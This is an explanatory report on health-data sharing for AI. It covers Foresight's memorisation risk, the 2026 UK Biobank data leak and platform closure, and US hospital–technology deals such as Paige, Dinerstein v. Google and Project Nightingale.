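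Foresight is a file of several gigabytes. Its numbers may together hold traces of particular records, even though no single number stands for a patient or a disease. Millions of people have high blood pressure followed by a prescription for it, so a model that predicts the prescription doesn't expose anyone's record. But a patient such as Ruth may have a sequence of events that occurs only once. If training has fitted the model closely to her record, someone who knows her first five diagnoses could enter them and learn the sixth, perhaps a depression she has told nobody about. Dates make this easier. As medConfidential points out, the dates on which a woman gave birth to three or more children are almost certainly unique to her, and they remain in the data after her name is removed.

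A correct prediction does not prove that the model has memorised anyone, since depression might often follow acromegaly. Checking this requires comparing the model with one trained without Ruth's record. If the first model gives her depression a 90% probability and the second gives it 2%, the first model's prediction reveals information from her record. Retraining a model millions of times to test every patient is impractical. A more practical test compares the model's average accuracy on patients in the training data with its accuracy on similar patients outside it. But that average would barely change if the model had memorised a thousand people out of 57 million, and those would probably be the people with the most unusual histories.

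A checker who approves a table can be fairly sure of what it reveals, but anyone who obtains a copy of a model can query it without limit, and may later use an attack that did not exist when the checker approved it. Patients' objections are also harder to honour, because the model will keep whatever it learned from a patient's records unless the researchers retrain it, even if NHS England deletes those records from its database.

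When Foresight launched, an independent expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called privacy in such models an "open, unsolved scientific problem" and said the models should stay under NHS control. HDR UK's strategy mentions two projects working on the problem. SACRO-ML develops tools to help staff check research outputs, including AI models, and GRAIMatter drew up guidelines for releasing models from secure environments. In July 2025 medConfidential complained that the Foresight team had not assessed how it would prove that the model contained no personal data. NHS England replied that the model would not leave its secure environment.

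In its 2026 article, medConfidential proposes making that permanent, so that researchers test models inside the environment and release only their findings. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which found that the drug dexamethasone helped some groups of Covid-19 patients. Doctors could read that finding, question it and act on it.

The proposal suits research meant to produce findings, but Foresight's backers also wanted the model to warn the NHS about people at risk, which requires running it on current patients' records. Hospitals would need either a copy of the model, including whatever it has memorised, or permission to send their records to it. The researchers ruled out both for the time being in their slides, which confined the model and its predictions to the secure environment and the same Covid-19 agreement. Even if the doctors had never objected, hospitals would have needed new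 permissions to use Foresight.

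## The closure of UK Biobank's research platform in 2026

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers. Unlike the patients behind Foresight, who were never asked for consent, the volunteers had all agreed to let researchers around the world use their data. In April 2026 the charity learned that someone was offering records of all of them for sale on a Chinese website. It closed its research platform to every user on 23 April, and the platform was still closed in mid-November. The dispute was mostly about security, because the volunteers had agreed to research but not to a sale.

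### What the volunteers gave

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. At an assessment centre, each volunteer answered questions about health and lifestyle, had a physical examination and gave biological samples. They also agreed to let the charity follow their health through NHS records. The charity has since added every volunteer's full genome sequence, and it also holds protein levels from their blood and a large collection of scans.

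Foresight's data covered almost everyone in England but had no scans or blood tests. UK Biobank covers far fewer people in far more detail, so a model can learn how genes, blood proteins and habits relate to illnesses that appear years later. One AI method built on the data predicts the early onset of 38 age-related diseases, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). Other teams train models to measure organs and muscles in the scans. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the resource, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an article from BMJ Group. The government remained interested in the data for AI after the breach. In October 2026, while the platform was shut, the UK-backed programme Sovereign AI awarded a company £1.57 million to add immune measurements from 80,000 of the volunteers' blood samples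 (EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026)).

### From downloads to a platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it let approved teams download a copy of the data. Each team's institution signed a three-year contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure, share them with nobody and delete them at the end. At first, teams had to state their research question in advance and received data chosen to answer it. From 2016, UK Biobank also supplied broad datasets for exploratory work, which suited machine learning because teams training a model rarely know beforehand which measurements will matter. By 2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies, according to the oversight committee's report on the breach, published in June (UK Biobank, 2026).

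Genome sequences for half a million people were too large to send out this way, so in 2020 UK Biobank set up its Research Analysis Platform, where researchers run their analyses on cloud computers in the UK. UK Biobank chose the software firm DNAnexus and Amazon Web Services to build the platform, according to Bio-IT World's *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing* (2024). Drug companies that had helped pay for the sequencing used it first, and other researchers joined in September 2021. They could not download the sequences but could still download most other data.

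In 2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all use of its data. New projects had to work there, and existing projects could no longer download data, though about 3,000 kept their existing copies until their contracts ended. Researchers who worked on scans objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank granted exemptions. About 200 institutions held one by 2026.

UK Biobank built the platform because of the size of its data, not in response to the 2026 scandal. The charity had decided to end routine downloads almost two years before the listings appeared.

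### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

UK Biobank was already under criticism in the spring of 2026. In March the *Guardian* reported that researchers had repeatedly and accidentally uploaded volunteers' data to GitHub, a website for sharing computer code. Journals commonly ask researchers to publish their code, and some researchers had posted the data with it. UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal notices to have files removed. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates. The charity's chief executive, Collins (2026), told participants that he had no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified".

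On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, an Alibaba marketplace where people sell to one another. Staff found more than 160 related listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered summary statistics that anyone can download for free, or help with analysis, but three offered records of individual volunteers.

The first listing advertised data on all 500,000 participants. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer and traced the seller's screenshots to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's account and taken the data. Staff traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, which blamed a temporary employee who had also used a registered researcher's account.

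The remaining case is still unexplained. A screenshot in the listing showed identifiers that UK Biobank had supplied to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But the hospital examined the seller's dataset and found that the data were not its own, and UK Biobank matched them to a different project, led from a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank can trace leaks like this by comparing the codes and values in a leaked table with its records of what it supplied to each project.

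UK Biobank and ministers said they believed that nobody had bought the data, but their evidence is limited. The committee admitted that it relied heavily on what the hospitals and their researchers had said and could verify little of it. It also reported that a firm working for UK Biobank had obtained an extract from the Tongji listing, so at least one seller was able to deliver. An independent expert who advised the committee noted that UK Biobank might never have known about the sales without the email, since its monitoring had missed every listing.

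The records had no names, addresses or NHS numbers. They could include sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). UK Biobank also withholds rare occupations and exact dates of birth, and blurs faces in brain scans. It says that in 14 years nobody has identified a volunteer without that person's active cooperation.

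Luc Rocher of Oxford, the lead author of the 2019 estimate of how easily people can be re-identified, finds this less reassuring. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Rocher pointed to a *Guardian* test that picked a participant out of leaked data using only two facts. UK Biobank does not count the case because the participant had agreed to help, but a relative or colleague might know the same two facts and would not need permission.

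### Why no check stopped the files

After 2024 the platform marked UK Biobank's own files as non-downloadable, but it let researchers download files they had made themselves so that they could take away their results. Someone could open a locked table of volunteers, save an altered copy and download it as though it were a result. UK Biobank believes that the data left this way in all three cases. Its contract and training forbade this, but no person or program checked files before they left. The platform's supplier looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

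UK Biobank had planned the obvious safeguard, output checking, but was still buying the system when the listings appeared. It had spent most of 2025 on the specification and invited bids in February 2026. It wanted an automated system because it estimated that checking by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff.

An automatic check is hard to build because a file's size doesn't show whether it contains data about individuals. A table with one row for each of 500,000 volunteers and ten short columns takes up about 30 megabytes. The results of an ordinary genetic study have one row for each genome position tested, perhaps ten million, and can reach 600 megabytes while revealing nothing about any one person. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* lists a limit on file size among the measures UK Biobank was adding, but such a limit could block the harmless file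 and let the dangerous one through. The system has to work out what each row represents. UK Biobank plans to keep outgoing files in a holding area, where an AI-based "decision engine" will examine them and refer doubtful ones to staff.

That difficulty does not explain why there was no manual check in the meantime. The committee acknowledged that one could have been ready sooner, and UK Biobank apologised for being too slow to police how researchers used the data.

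### The closure and the nine recommendations

UK Biobank informed the government of the listings on 20 April. Three days later it shut the platform, stopped all running analyses and emailed 28,582 researchers, and a minister informed the House of Commons. The committee's report attributes the closure in one passage to a government request and in another to a suggestion by UK Biobank. Either way, the listings caused the closure, since nobody had planned it before they appeared.

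UK Biobank barred the Second Xiangya, Tongji and Beijing Chao-Yang hospitals, along with the China-Japan Union Hospital, which had worked with Beijing Chao-Yang. It did not bar China as a whole, which had accounted for about one in five successful applications. The ICO began a criminal inquiry into whether a third party had committed an offence. Misuse also occurred outside China. According to medConfidential's *Biobank's (April) Breach in Context*, UK Biobank has mentioned sanctioning Yale for an earlier failure, though the campaign group could find no obvious sign of a project closed for breaking the rules.

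The committee reported on 1 June, and the charity's board accepted all nine of its recommendations.

| | Subject | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal reporting | Tell a committee of the board about any incident within 24 hours |
| 2 | Contact with volunteers | Be able to write to all of them on the same day |
| 3 | UK Biobank's own systems | Commission an outside security review |
| 4 | Access procedures | Review them from end to end, including sanctions on researchers |
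| 5 | Monitoring | Set up a dedicated security team |
| 6 | Data already downloaded | Remove as much as possible from researchers and audit the results |
| 7 | Downloads from the platform | Check files before they leave, by hand at first |
| 8 | Re-identification | Commission research on the risk, taking account of new AI models |
| 9 | Appetite for risk | Decide again how much risk the board will accept |

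The sixth and seventh change what researchers can do with the data. Recalling old copies is harder, because about 700 institutions with expired contracts had never confirmed that they deleted their data. Another 1,200 or so projects still legitimately held copies in April 2026, and the last of them could keep theirs until April 2027. England's health data body had the same problem in 2014, when most recipients with expired agreements failed to confirm deletion.

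UK Biobank can now enforce its rules more effectively because it will readmit only institutions that have met all their obligations, including deletion. A compliant researcher may therefore have to wait because a colleague in another department has not filled in a form. UK Biobank cannot recall the copies that are already online. medConfidential's *consolidated biobank questions* (2026) treats the takedown notices as proof that UK Biobank had lost control of its dataset.

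UK Biobank is also ending the exemptions that let researchers download data. It stopped accepting new requests by 1 July (UK Biobank, *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?*, 2026), and most existing exemptions expire at the end of 2026.

### What had reopened by December

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May, but in the summer it announced a phased return from September. Collins (2026) explained in *UKB-RAP* that researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not take any results away. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. The committee's more detailed timetable scheduled the AI-based part for between April and June 2027.

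UK Biobank had promised not to reopen the platform before output checks existed. It kept that promise by reopening without exports, so that nothing could leave. This made the platform much less useful in the meantime. A doctoral student, for example, could run an analysis and see the result on screen but could not put the figure in a thesis.

The platform had still not reopened by the end of September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* had set three conditions, including that outside experts confirm the platform was secure and that the public bodies that supply health records be satisfied with it. On 22 October Collins wrote that a security firm had given its approval but the government and the data suppliers had not yet done so, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November.

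By early December UK Biobank does not seem to have announced that anyone had regained access to the platform. The closest thing to a sign is the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), which mentions the "staged reopening" and invites local users to a meeting on 16 December about what people can take off the platform. UK Biobank has also postponed its next data release to the first half of 2027, according to its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

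### Models trained on volunteers' data

The committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on volunteers' records into reproducing them. It asked for a faster review of the problem, but no rule on trained models seems to have followed. While exports are suspended, a model trained on the platform will presumably have to stay there.

When exports resume, automated output checks will have difficulty with models trained on Biobank's data. Like Foresight, these models contain no rows of data to inspect, so the checks could approve them because they do not look like data, or reject them all.

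The recall leaves a similar gap because it covers datasets, and the committee did not mention models that teams had already trained on downloaded scans or records. A team could truthfully confirm that it had deleted its data and still keep a model that had memorised part of the data.

### What the closure cost, and who left

Researchers told UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded milestones. Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that "work has ground to a halt" for students and postdocs. UK Biobank waived its charges for the closure period and extended every project by six months, but these measures do not help a student whose own funding ran out in the meantime.

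UK Biobank's help desk received 97 messages about the closure in the first two weeks. That is few for 28,582 researchers, but at that point they still expected the platform back in early May. Complaints from later in the year would be better evidence of the harm.

Thomas called the recommendations "perhaps unnecessarily strong". Her field has the best case for an exception. Researchers developing new ways to analyse scans have to work with the images directly, and she says the platform cannot support their models, which can take months to develop and run. They also need images of patients, because a model trained only on healthy muscle may fail on someone with a neuromuscular disease. Without exemptions, she said, this work will stop. Her objection is about computing as much as privacy, so a better platform could address part of it. UK Biobank plans to seek bids for a new one in the second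 half of 2027.

Very few volunteers left. UK Biobank emailed or wrote to the roughly 425,000 people it could still contact, and by 22 May it had received 276 requests to withdraw and confirmed 158. The confirmed withdrawals amount to about one person in 2,700. By comparison, 1.3 million NHS patients opted out in a single month in 2021. Earlier press reports about insurers' use of the data had led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China had led to 166. Even if everyone still undecided in May had also left, the effect on research would have been too small to measure.

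The contrast with the NHS opt-outs probably reflects how people came to be in the data. Biobank's volunteers had chosen to take part and given up time to do it, while many NHS patients first heard of the 2021 plan from people urging them to object. The volunteers complained mostly about being told late. The committee found that the most upset were those who had learned of the breach from the news before UK Biobank wrote to them, which took until 7 May.

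### Whether UK Biobank should have checked sooner

UK Biobank's defence is that in 2012 downloads were the normal way to share research data, and that the software behind today's secure environments did not exist. It vetted researchers, approved projects, removed identifiers and relied on contracts. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on its access committee, told the Science Media Centre that locking data away is the only way to keep them completely safe, but that doing so causes real though "rarely visible" delays to medicine.

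*Trust without safeguards*, another article from BMJ Group, calls UK Biobank an outlier. It argues that for more than twenty years, British data services have let researchers analyse records but required an independent review of the results before release, because researchers are not experts in what a table might reveal.

The committee's own account supports the critics on this point. UK Biobank said that it followed the Five Safes, principles that the Office for National Statistics first published in 2003. One of them is safe outputs, which UK Biobank took to mean reviewing researchers' publications. Publications appear months or years after the files have left, so reviewing them could not have stopped anyone from exporting a table of volunteers.

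The defence is therefore reasonable for 2012 but weak for 2021, when UK Biobank opened a modern platform to everyone and let people take files from it without checks. Outside scrutiny did not force a change. In 2025, NHS England audited how UK Biobank sublicensed data and rated the risk as low, but an audit of licensing procedures would not necessarily have revealed that anyone could rename a table and download it.

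### GP records must wait for the checks

In February 2026, two months before the breach, the government agreed to give UK Biobank its volunteers' coded GP records, under the directions that opened the pandemic GP collection to studies whose participants had consented. Unlike Scotland and Wales, England had no central way to supply such records, although according to medConfidential UK Biobank already held GP data on 230,000 people. The full set should roughly double the recorded cases of some conditions that GPs usually manage, such as dementia, depression and arthritis. When a model is trained to predict dementia from hospital records alone, many people with the disease are labelled as healthy, so the GP records would improve both its training and evaluation data.

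NHS England took over legal responsibility for the GP records, which removed a worry that had made many practices reluctant to share them. The shared records will not include notes or letters. UK Biobank will receive the records only after it signs a data sharing agreement, and researchers will see them only after the Department of Health and Social Care approves the platform's security.

In 2025, before the scandal, UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed to keep GP records off the platform until output checks were in place. The planned automated system for these checks was meant partly to satisfy NHS England. The breach probably delayed the release of the GP records but did not reverse the decision to share them. UK Biobank expects the platform to be ready for NHS England to assess as a secure data environment by the end of 2027.

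Other holders of genetic data also have new guidance. The minister said in the April statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026), that guidance on controlling research data would come "soon", so officials had probably started writing it before the listings appeared. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) followed on 2 July and uses the Five Safes framework, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

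### Advice to the Health Data Research Service

The government is also setting up the Health Data Research Service, which is meant to give researchers a single, faster route to health data held in secure environments. The government has committed £500 million to it, and the charity Wellcome has pledged £100 million. medConfidential points out that the funding lasts only five years.

The PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, urges the service to treat the UK Biobank breach as a test of its own plans and to set the same requirements for every organisation that supplies data. It also wants a public AI strategy that explains how developers will train and audit models inside the secure environments and limit memorisation. In its view, saying that the work happens somewhere secure is not enough. In a March paper, medConfidential (2026) asked for one public register of every use of health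 data, covering the service itself, HDR UK and the regional environments. GPs might have learned of Foresight from such a register before reading about it in the press.

Rocher would go further and keep researchers away from the records altogether. With OpenSAFELY, the Oxford system that the BMA supports, researchers send in their code, and the system runs it on the records and returns only the results. A thief with a borrowed login would have no table to copy. This works well for questions that can be written down in advance, such as how many people on a drug later had a stroke, but less well for Thomas's colleagues, who need to look at an image to see why their model misread it.

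## American hospitals and technology companies

After the English scandals, a national body could usually stop the data sharing. Ministers halted two collections of GP records, and NHS England paused Foresight. The United States had no national collection to halt, because each hospital or hospital chain holds its own patients' records and decides which companies may use them.

Three American hospital systems' deals to share data with technology companies led to disputes in 2018 and 2019. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, gave a start-up called Paige exclusive use of its tissue slides. The University of Chicago's hospital sent Google records with patients' names removed but treatment dates included. Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain, let Google handle records that identified patients. Sloan Kettering changed its rules on who could profit from such deals, but neither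 Paige nor Google seems to have lost any data because of the disputes.

| | Sloan Kettering and Paige | Chicago and Google | Ascension and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 25 million tissue slides, with pathologists' notes | Records of all adult patients, January 2010 to June 2016 | Records of nearly 50 million patients in 21 states |
| Could the company see who the patients were? | Not if they had withheld consent | Not directly, but it had the dates of treatment | Yes, a limited number of its staff could |
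| What the company could do | Develop and sell diagnostic software | Train and test models that predict medical events | Store the records and build tools for Ascension's staff |
| How the dispute ended | New conflict-of-interest rules | Two courts dismissed the lawsuit | No published finding from the federal inquiry |

### Sloan Kettering's slides and Paige

To diagnose cancer, a pathologist examines a thin slice of the patient's tissue on a glass slide. Sloan Kettering had kept 25 million slides and decades of its pathologists' conclusions about them. Together they make good training data, because developers can compare a model's answer for each image with the pathologist's.

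Paige launched in February 2018 with $25 million from investors. According to *Paige.AI Lands $25 Million Series A Financing and 25 Million Slides*, a reposted account of the launch, the hospital had exclusively licensed the slides and its own work in computational pathology to Paige. The NYS Science & Technology Law Center says the licence was for eight years. The licence was not exclusive for slides from federally funded research.

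Several hospital leaders stood to gain from the deal. ProPublica, which investigated it jointly with the *New York Times*, reported that the company's three founders were the chair of the hospital's pathology department, the head of one of its laboratories and a member of its executive board. Three other board members had invested in the company. The hospital received about 9% of the company in return for the data.

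Staff pathologists thought it unfair that the founders owned shares in a company that relied on 60 years of the whole department's work. They also objected that a business was using patients' data without the patients' knowledge. Some had learned of the deal online.

David Klimstra, the pathology chairman, answered that an ethics board had approved the project. He said the hospital would strip all personal health information from the images and notes of patients who had not agreed to share their results. Gregory Raskin, a hospital vice-president, said that 30 to 40% of patients typically do not consent. Paige therefore still received these patients' data, but without the personal health information. If they had as many slides on average as other patients, between 7.5 and 10 million of the 25 million slides were theirs.

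American privacy law allowed this because HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data. Alexander Capron, who teaches medical ethics, told ProPublica that courts have generally ruled against patients in disputes over who owns their tissue. The hospital faced more legal risk under charity law. A charity that does business with its insiders must be able to show that it did not give them assets for less than they were worth. Sloan Kettering had not asked an independent valuer to price the archive or invited other companies to bid.

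Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, defended the insiders' investments by saying that nobody else would take the risk. "We were desperate," he said. But Klimstra told colleagues that Google had twice asked for the slides and been turned down, which makes Beattie's defense harder to accept. Beattie replied that the hospital had never had serious talks with Google. Without a valuation or a rival bid, outsiders could not tell whether 9% was a fair price.

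### What Sloan Kettering changed, and what Paige built

The dispute over Paige broke out days after the hospital's chief medical officer, José Baselga, resigned for failing to disclose payments from drug companies. The hospital's reforms addressed both cases. In September 2018 it proposed that payments to its representatives on company boards go to the hospital, ProPublica reported, and Klimstra said he would give up his shares in Paige. In January 2019, according to ProPublica, the hospital barred its top executives from the boards of drug and health care companies. It also barred its own board members from investing in start-ups it had helped found.

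The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton interviewed 36 people for the hospital and reviewed 25,000 documents. It found "a number of instances of serious noncompliance" with the conflict-of-interest policies, according to BioSpace's *Independent Review Shows Memorial Sloan Kettering Leaders Repeatedly Violated Conflict of Interest*, but did not conclude that patients had come to harm. Two other cancer centres, Dana-Farber in Boston and Fred Hutchinson in Seattle, began reconsidering their own policies.

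The scandal clearly caused these reforms, which would have barred the three board members from investing in Paige. But the rules concerned who could profit, and they didn't change the licence or the treatment of patients who had not consented. The hospital also became reluctant to promote its work with big data. It dropped "Harnessing Big Data" as the theme of its annual fundraising campaign, according to KFF Health News' *Sloan Kettering Pivots Away From Highlighting Artificial Intelligence In Fundraising Campaign*.

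Paige kept the slides and trained a series of models on them. Its model Virchow was trained on 1.5 million slides, while the main public collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas, has about 30,000, according to *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023). Private access therefore gave Paige about 50 times as many slides as a university team could download. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2024) gives an average of 12.4 slides per patient for Virchow, which implies about 120,000 patients. A later version, Virchow2, used 3.1 million slides from 225,401 patients at institutions around the world.

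Virchow was trained on exclusively licensed data, and at first only its owner, Paige, could test it. The 2023 comparison left it out because Paige had not released its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

Regulators cleared Paige's software for helping to diagnose prostate cancer, and the company had raised more than $220 million by 2021. In August 2025 Tempus, which builds AI for cancer care, agreed to buy Paige for $81.25 million, mostly in Tempus shares. MedTech Dive reports that the purchase would give Tempus control of almost 7 million digitised slides from 45 countries. Fierce Biotech's *Tempus claims AI pathology developer Paige in $81M deal* describes the slides as licensed from Sloan Kettering, so the hospital probably supplied a large share of them. The sale passed patients' images to a company that had no part in the 2018 agreement.

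At that price, a 9% stake would have been worth about $7 million, or less if later investors had diluted it. This does not show whether the hospital sold too cheaply in 2018, because Paige may have been worth little for reasons unrelated to the slides.

### The dates in Chicago's records

In December 2016 the University of Chicago agreed to send Google the records of every adult its hospital had treated as an inpatient, outpatient or emergency patient between 1 January 2010 and 30 June 2016. The agreement allowed Google to use the records to build and test models that predict medical events, but not to identify anyone. The university received a perpetual licence to use the finished models in its own non-commercial research.

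Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, combined the Chicago records with others from the University of California, San Francisco, for a total of 216,221 hospital stays by 114,003 patients. They put everything in each patient's record in order of time and divided the records into almost 47 billion pieces, such as one word of a doctor's note or the name of one medicine. They then trained models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, stay a week or longer, or come back unexpectedly within 30 days, and which diagnoses the hospital would list at discharge.

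The score for predicting death is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A day after admission, the new models scored 0.95 at one hospital and 0.93 at the other, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for an older method that used 28 measurements. At the first hospital, staff following the new model's alerts would have had to check about seven patients to find one who was going to die, compared with 14 under the older method.

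Scores for predicting unexpected returns to hospital improved less, from about 0.7 to 0.77 and 0.76. Rajkomar and colleagues trained and tested on old records, and they acknowledged that only trials on current patients could show whether the predictions improve care. They could not share the records, so nobody else could repeat the work on the same data.

They described the records as de-identified, except that Chicago's kept the dates of service. Chicago also supplied doctors' notes with identifying details removed. The dates ruled out HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, but the records could still qualify as a "limited data set" under the Privacy Rule. To create one, a hospital must remove names, telephone numbers, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but it can keep dates, towns and ZIP codes. It can then share the records for research without asking patients, provided the recipient signs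 an agreement not to identify or contact them. Ethics boards at both hospitals had also waived consent or found that the study did not need it.

Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued the university and Google in 2019. He had entered the hospital on 4 June 2015 for three days and again on 25 June for two nights. Few other patients are likely to have had the same two stays. He said the Google apps on his smartphone reported his location, so Google could in principle have matched his movements to the dates of his stays and found his record. He did not claim that Google had done so.

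The research may not have needed real dates. A hospital can shift all of one patient's dates by the same random number of days, which hides when she was there but keeps the intervals between her visits. Of the two hospitals' records, only Chicago's kept the true dates, and the models did about equally well at both. The hospitals had different patients, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it supports the complaint that Google received more data than it needed.

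### Why the courts dismissed the claim

Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed *Dinerstein v. Google* in September 2020, though she thought the university might well have broken a promise. HIPAA forbids a hospital to sell identifiable records without the patient's written permission, and the university's privacy notice promised not to do this. Google paid no money, but the rule also covers payment in kind, and Pallmeyer found it plausible that the university's perpetual licence to use Google's models was such a payment. A hospital that shares records for research may accept a fee to cover the cost of preparing them, but the licence was not a fee of that kind.

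Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so Dinerstein had sued for breach of contract, a claim that requires a financial loss in Illinois. He argued that he had paid too much for care that came without the promised privacy, or that the university owed him a royalty. Pallmeyer rejected both arguments. She did not accept that part of a hospital bill pays for confidentiality, and patients have no property right in their medical information that would earn a royalty. Courts in some other states let patients sue for breach of medical confidence, but no Illinois court had done so, and she declined to allow such a claim.

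In July 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case for a more basic reason. Federal courts can hear only people who have suffered a real injury or are about to, and *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023) held that Dinerstein met neither condition. Nobody had identified him from the records. The risk that Google might do so later was speculative, because its contract forbade it and he had not claimed that Google intended to. The judges also held that a breach of contract was not an injury in itself and that the university's profit did not cause him a loss. They added that in Illinois a patient's records belong to the hospital.

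Pallmeyer had taken a different view of injury, comparing the sharing of someone's private records to trespass, which a landowner can take to court even if the trespasser damages nothing. A drawback of the appeal judges' view is that patients would rarely find out that a company had identified them. But treating any disclosure as an injury would expose hospitals to lawsuits over research that had harmed nobody.

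The appeal judges ruled only on the question of injury, so they never decided whether the exchange was an unlawful sale. A hospital that exchanges patients' records for AI models therefore has no ruling in its favour on that point. Other courts may also be more receptive to patients' claims. Garmisa reports in the *Chicago Law Bulletin* that judges in New York and Washington, D.C. have since rejected the appeal court's reasoning about broken contracts. The English claim over the Royal Free's records also ended without a decision on whether the sharing was lawful. It failed because the 1.6 million patients did not all have the same interest in it.

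### Project Nightingale

In November 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Google was collecting the health records of Ascension's patients under the code name Project Nightingale. POZ, a health magazine that summarised the reporting, said that the records covered nearly 50 million people in 21 states and that nobody had informed them.

Google and Ascension had signed the business associate agreement that HIPAA requires. According to Google's account, *Our partnership with Ascension* (Shaukat, 2019), the company was moving Ascension's data to its cloud, supplying office software, and testing tools that would show doctors and nurses a patient's information in one place. Google said a limited number of its employees, approved by Ascension, could handle identifiable records while they set up the system. It promised to use the records only for these services, to keep them separate from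 its consumer data and from other hospitals' records, and not to use them to sell advertising.

Ascension (2019) called the project "anything but secret". Google had mentioned it on its July earnings call, and Ascension had briefed its managers and clinical leaders and involved nurses at the test sites. This answers the charge that staff did not know, but patients were unlikely to have learned of the project from an earnings call.

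HIPAA does not require a hospital to ask patients before it shares records with a business associate. In *Google-Ascension deal comes as concerns rise on use of health data*, written for the American Medical Association, O'Reilly treated it as an open question whether a business associate may use the records to build AI that it later sells to others. Google's promises did not fully answer this question, because Google could keep every record inside Ascension's part of the cloud, improve a search tool by testing it there, and then sell the better tool to another hospital.

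The federal health department's Office for Civil Rights opened an inquiry into what it called a "mass collection of individuals' medical records", The Independent reported in *Project Nightingale*. Senators conducted a separate inquiry, found Google's answers incomplete and put their questions to Ascension, according to HIPAA Journal. The Office for Civil Rights does not seem to have published a result. In July 2021 the journalist Todd Feathers requested its correspondence with Google and Ascension, and the last status shown for that request in *Project Nightingale investigation documents* (Feathers, 2021) is "In Process".

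Google's work with Ascension resembled its subsidiary DeepMind's work at the Royal Free. In both cases a hospital gave a technology company identifiable records, without telling patients, so that the company could develop or test a tool for clinicians. Ascension's records covered about 30 times as many people as the Royal Free's. The British regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law, partly because patients would not have expected their records to be used this way. In the United States, HIPAA mainly requires the hospital to have the right contract with the company, whatever its patients expect.

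Google and Ascension continued their partnership after the scandal. Google had been testing Care Studio, its record-search tool, with a small group of clinicians in Nashville and Jacksonville, according to Google's *Our Care Studio pilot is expanding to more clinicians*. In February 2021, Ascension praised the "remarkable progress" of the previous year (Ascension, 2021). MedCity News' *Google, Ascension expand pilot of health record search tool* (2021) reported that about 250 clinicians were to have access.

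That August, Google dissolved its health division and moved its 570 employees to other parts of the company. MedCity News (2021) connected this with the departure of the division's head, and Google said that some projects would continue. Google closed Streams, the British app it had inherited from DeepMind, but kept Care Studio, the American project that had caused an outcry. It said it wanted to concentrate on a single clinical tool, according to MobiHealthNews.

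### Whether the terms of access changed

These cases may show that American scandals change the terms on which companies get data but not how much they get. The claim about the amount is well supported. Paige kept its licence and added slides from elsewhere, and Google expanded its pilot at Ascension. Other hospital groups also continued to work with technology companies. Microsoft's researchers and staff of Providence, another large hospital group, were still producing pathology models together in July 2026, when they released the ones described in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2026).

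There is less evidence that the scandals changed contract terms. Sloan Kettering changed its rules for executives and board members, but this affected who may profit from the data, not how it may be used. Chicago's contract had forbidden Google to identify patients since December 2016, more than two years before the lawsuit, and HIPAA requires that clause in any agreement for a limited data set. Google says its agreement with Ascension was in place from the start. If later contracts contain the same protections, the scandals may not be the reason.

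Federal policy was also moving towards more sharing. O'Reilly reported that, at the time of the Ascension dispute, health officials were about to finish rules that would require records to be shared in cases where the law had only permitted it. The rules were meant to let patients read their own records through apps, whose makers might have no duty to keep the information private. The American Medical Association cited the outcry over Ascension when it asked for conditions on those apps.

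### The market in de-identified records

Since then American hospitals have found ways to offer records to many users at once. A group of hospital systems founded Truveta, which pools their de-identified records and sells access to researchers and drug companies. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for their records, runs a pool called Cosmos, which hospitals can search if they contribute de-identified records. The Mayo Clinic, a hospital group based in Minnesota, set up the Mayo Clinic Platform, where companies can develop and test models on de-identified records that stay under Mayo's control. This resembles an English secure data environment, though Mayo adopted it without the pressure of a national scandal.

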